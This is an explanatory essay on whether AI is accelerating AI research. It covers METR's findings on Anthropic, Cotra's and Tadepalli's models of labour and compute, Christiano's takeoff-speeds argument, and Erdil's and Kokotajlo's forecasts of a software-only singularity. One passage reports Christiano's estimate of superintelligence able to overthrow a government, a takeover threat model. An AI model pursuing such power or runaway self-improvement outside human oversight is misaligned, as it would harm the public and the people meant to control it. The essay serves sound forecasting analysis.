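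Both companies may be right about themselves. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process from an idea to a better model, and parts of a process can become much faster without making the whole much faster. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa on the same subject, one reader points out that if work other than coding took half of a team's time, and coding couldn't replace any of it, even instant coding could at most double the team's output. Another commenter says that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that it finds good ones about as often as before. Anthropic may have automated more of the process than Google, or may have been better at reorganising the rest around AI.

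Google's position also seems less settled than its report suggests. In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The safety report and the interview may use different standards for "significant", so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make it unwise to treat Google as proof that AI has no effect on research speed.

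### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that, because models improve through more computing power for training as well as through better methods. Suppose that methods used to supply 60 percent of progress and computing power 40 percent. If the contribution of computing power stays the same, methods have to supply 160 instead of 60 to double the total, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

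Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ L^0.5 × C^0.5

If only labour increases, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12-fold. Cotra stresses that tenfold means each researcher doing ten days of work in one, which adds far more to progress than having ten times the staff.

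In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, in which tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labour if nothing else changes, but only three times the labour if computing power for experiments also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training is a different use of computing power from running experiments.

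The objection bears more on how partial AI hastens the full goal than on whether it does. If Anthropic pays for the extra computers with money from selling its existing models, or borrows against future sales, partial AI is still the cause of the acceleration. But this route is slower. An improved model can help every researcher on the day it is ready, while a data centre takes time to build and its chips have to be manufactured. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is real but less likely to reinforce itself.

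### Solved or worked around

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and the answer can be checked. AI could therefore be advancing quickly on one part of the full goal while developers avoid the rest, as METEO's developers did with translation. The obvious candidates for the avoided parts are learning over long periods, open-ended judgement and physical work.

Developers have so far mostly worked around the first of these with better harnesses, such as the one that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Existing tests of learning have large gaps, so nobody can say with much confidence how quickly the underlying limit is easing.

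Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, provide more evidence on judgement. They describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. But the same models improve very fast on tasks with a clear measure of success. In six months, the best ones went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

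Epoch AI has also warned that the acceleration it measured since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. But METR later reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours about half the time, and that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Neither finding shows that models can choose a worthwhile task for themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers there saw "signs of life".

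Physical work is the furthest behind. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be impressive, but it falls far short of Cotra's threshold of maintaining power stations without people.

Perhaps none of this delays the full goal by much. In the earlier cases, people had to solve the problems that the weak form had avoided. AI might solve some of its own avoided problems if it first becomes good enough at AI research. That research requires judgement, and probably some ability to learn from months of failed experiments, but it doesn't require physical work. Physical work could therefore stay unsolved until quite late without slowing the research that eventually solves it. Poor judgement would be a much more serious obstacle because it would limit the research itself.

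### Christiano's argument for gradual arrival

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world gradually before it did so abruptly. He reasoned that because many people are trying to build useful AI, before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will probably have built one that is slightly worse but already valuable, so the powerful system will arrive in a world that earlier ones have changed.

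Christiano made this measurable. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Growth of 19 percent a year, several times the historical rate, would then come before growth of 100 percent.

A well-known objection is that a small improvement in AI might have a large effect. Human brains are not hugely different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans built cities and rockets. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so large gains remained untapped. AI companies try to make every system useful, so they should find the easy gains early.

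Christiano's answer is less convincing if the parts of a job depend on one another. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and a system is far better than any person at nine of them but lacks the tenth. It can help a worker but can't replace one. If an update then adds the tenth ability at an ordinary human level, the system becomes better at the job than any person, without ever having been about as good as one. A slightly worse version existed beforehand, as Christiano said it would, but it was worth much less.

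Existing AI roughly fits this profile, and long-term learning is the leading candidate for the missing ability. The jump would be smaller if that ability came in stages, with models able to learn over a week before they could learn over a year. Companies have a strong incentive to sell each stage as soon as it works. Even if the ability does come in stages, automating the last few percent of a job can raise a worker's output enormously.

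Gradual progress can also be fast. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Todd finds no large effect of AI on economic growth so far. If superintelligence arrived that soon, it would come before the economy had completed a four-year doubling. The sequence Christiano described in 2018 could still hold if the economic effects took several years to follow, but he now gives considerable weight to a future in which the warning from the economy comes too late.

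### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the same systems

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Their disagreement is smaller than the 13-year gap suggests, because full automation includes physical work and superintelligence need not. On the same question, whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

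Erdil thinks he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods while the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, perhaps until ten years of progress take six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years because he finds the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo puts the chance that companies fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly over half, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects present limitations, such as how much data models need to learn anything, to "melt away" as progress accelerates.

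A small calculation shows how such different dates can follow from the same starting point. Suppose AI's methods take T months to double in efficiency, and each further doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take 27 months if each took 20 percent less time than the last, and 13 years if each took 20 percent more. AI helps with the research in both cases, but in the second the remaining ideas get harder faster than the help improves. Neither man proposed these numbers, and a shortage of computers could end the process long before the tenth doubling.

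METR found that Anthropic's progress became faster, but this doesn't establish whether q is above or below 1. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, each doubling would take equally long. Cotra writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and most of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about whether it will. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which supports Kokotajlo, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

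Erdil's views have changed a good deal. In the earlier interview with Patel, a section on his and Besiroglu's forecast is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". He now expects full automation by 2040, only 14 years away, though the earlier forecast may have used a different threshold. Kokotajlo would also expect Erdil's other predictions for 2027, that AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and fold laundry, so they won't help decide between their views. A better test is whether Anthropic's rate of progress rises well above twice the old rate without a matching increase in the computing power it gives its researchers.
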